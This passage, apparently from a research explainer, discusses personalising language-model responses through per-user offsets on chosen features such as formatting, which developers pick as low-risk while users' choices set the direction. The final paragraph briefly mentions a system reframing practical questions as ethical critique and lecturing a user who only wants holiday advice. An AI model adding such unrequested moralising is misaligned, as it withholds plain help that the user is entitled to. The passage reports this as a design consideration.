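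A user's offset from the average weights, δ_a, can differ from zero only for the chosen features, such as paragraphs versus lists. All other features keep the average weights. A penalty on large offsets keeps a new user's weights close to average until that user has made enough choices to justify a change. Those first few choices are more informative if the user sees pairs that differ strongly in format instead of random pairs.

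This divides the decision between developers, who decide which concepts people may adjust, and users, whose choices determine the direction. Movva and colleagues chose formatting because it poses few risks. Preferences about sustainability also vary considerably between annotators, but adjusting for them could give people answers that merely match their politics. A system that could personalise everything might predict choices better than one restricted in this way. Developers could also show users the format the system has inferred and let them change it, which would replace a guess from past votes with a preference the user has confirmed.

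Some concepts are hard to classify as either style or values. One of the features on which Community Alignment's annotators differ most is whether a response gives practical suggestions or reframes the question as an ethical or political critique. If developers treat this as style, users can switch off ethical objections, but if they treat it as values, someone who only wants practical advice about a holiday can't get the system to stop lecturing them.
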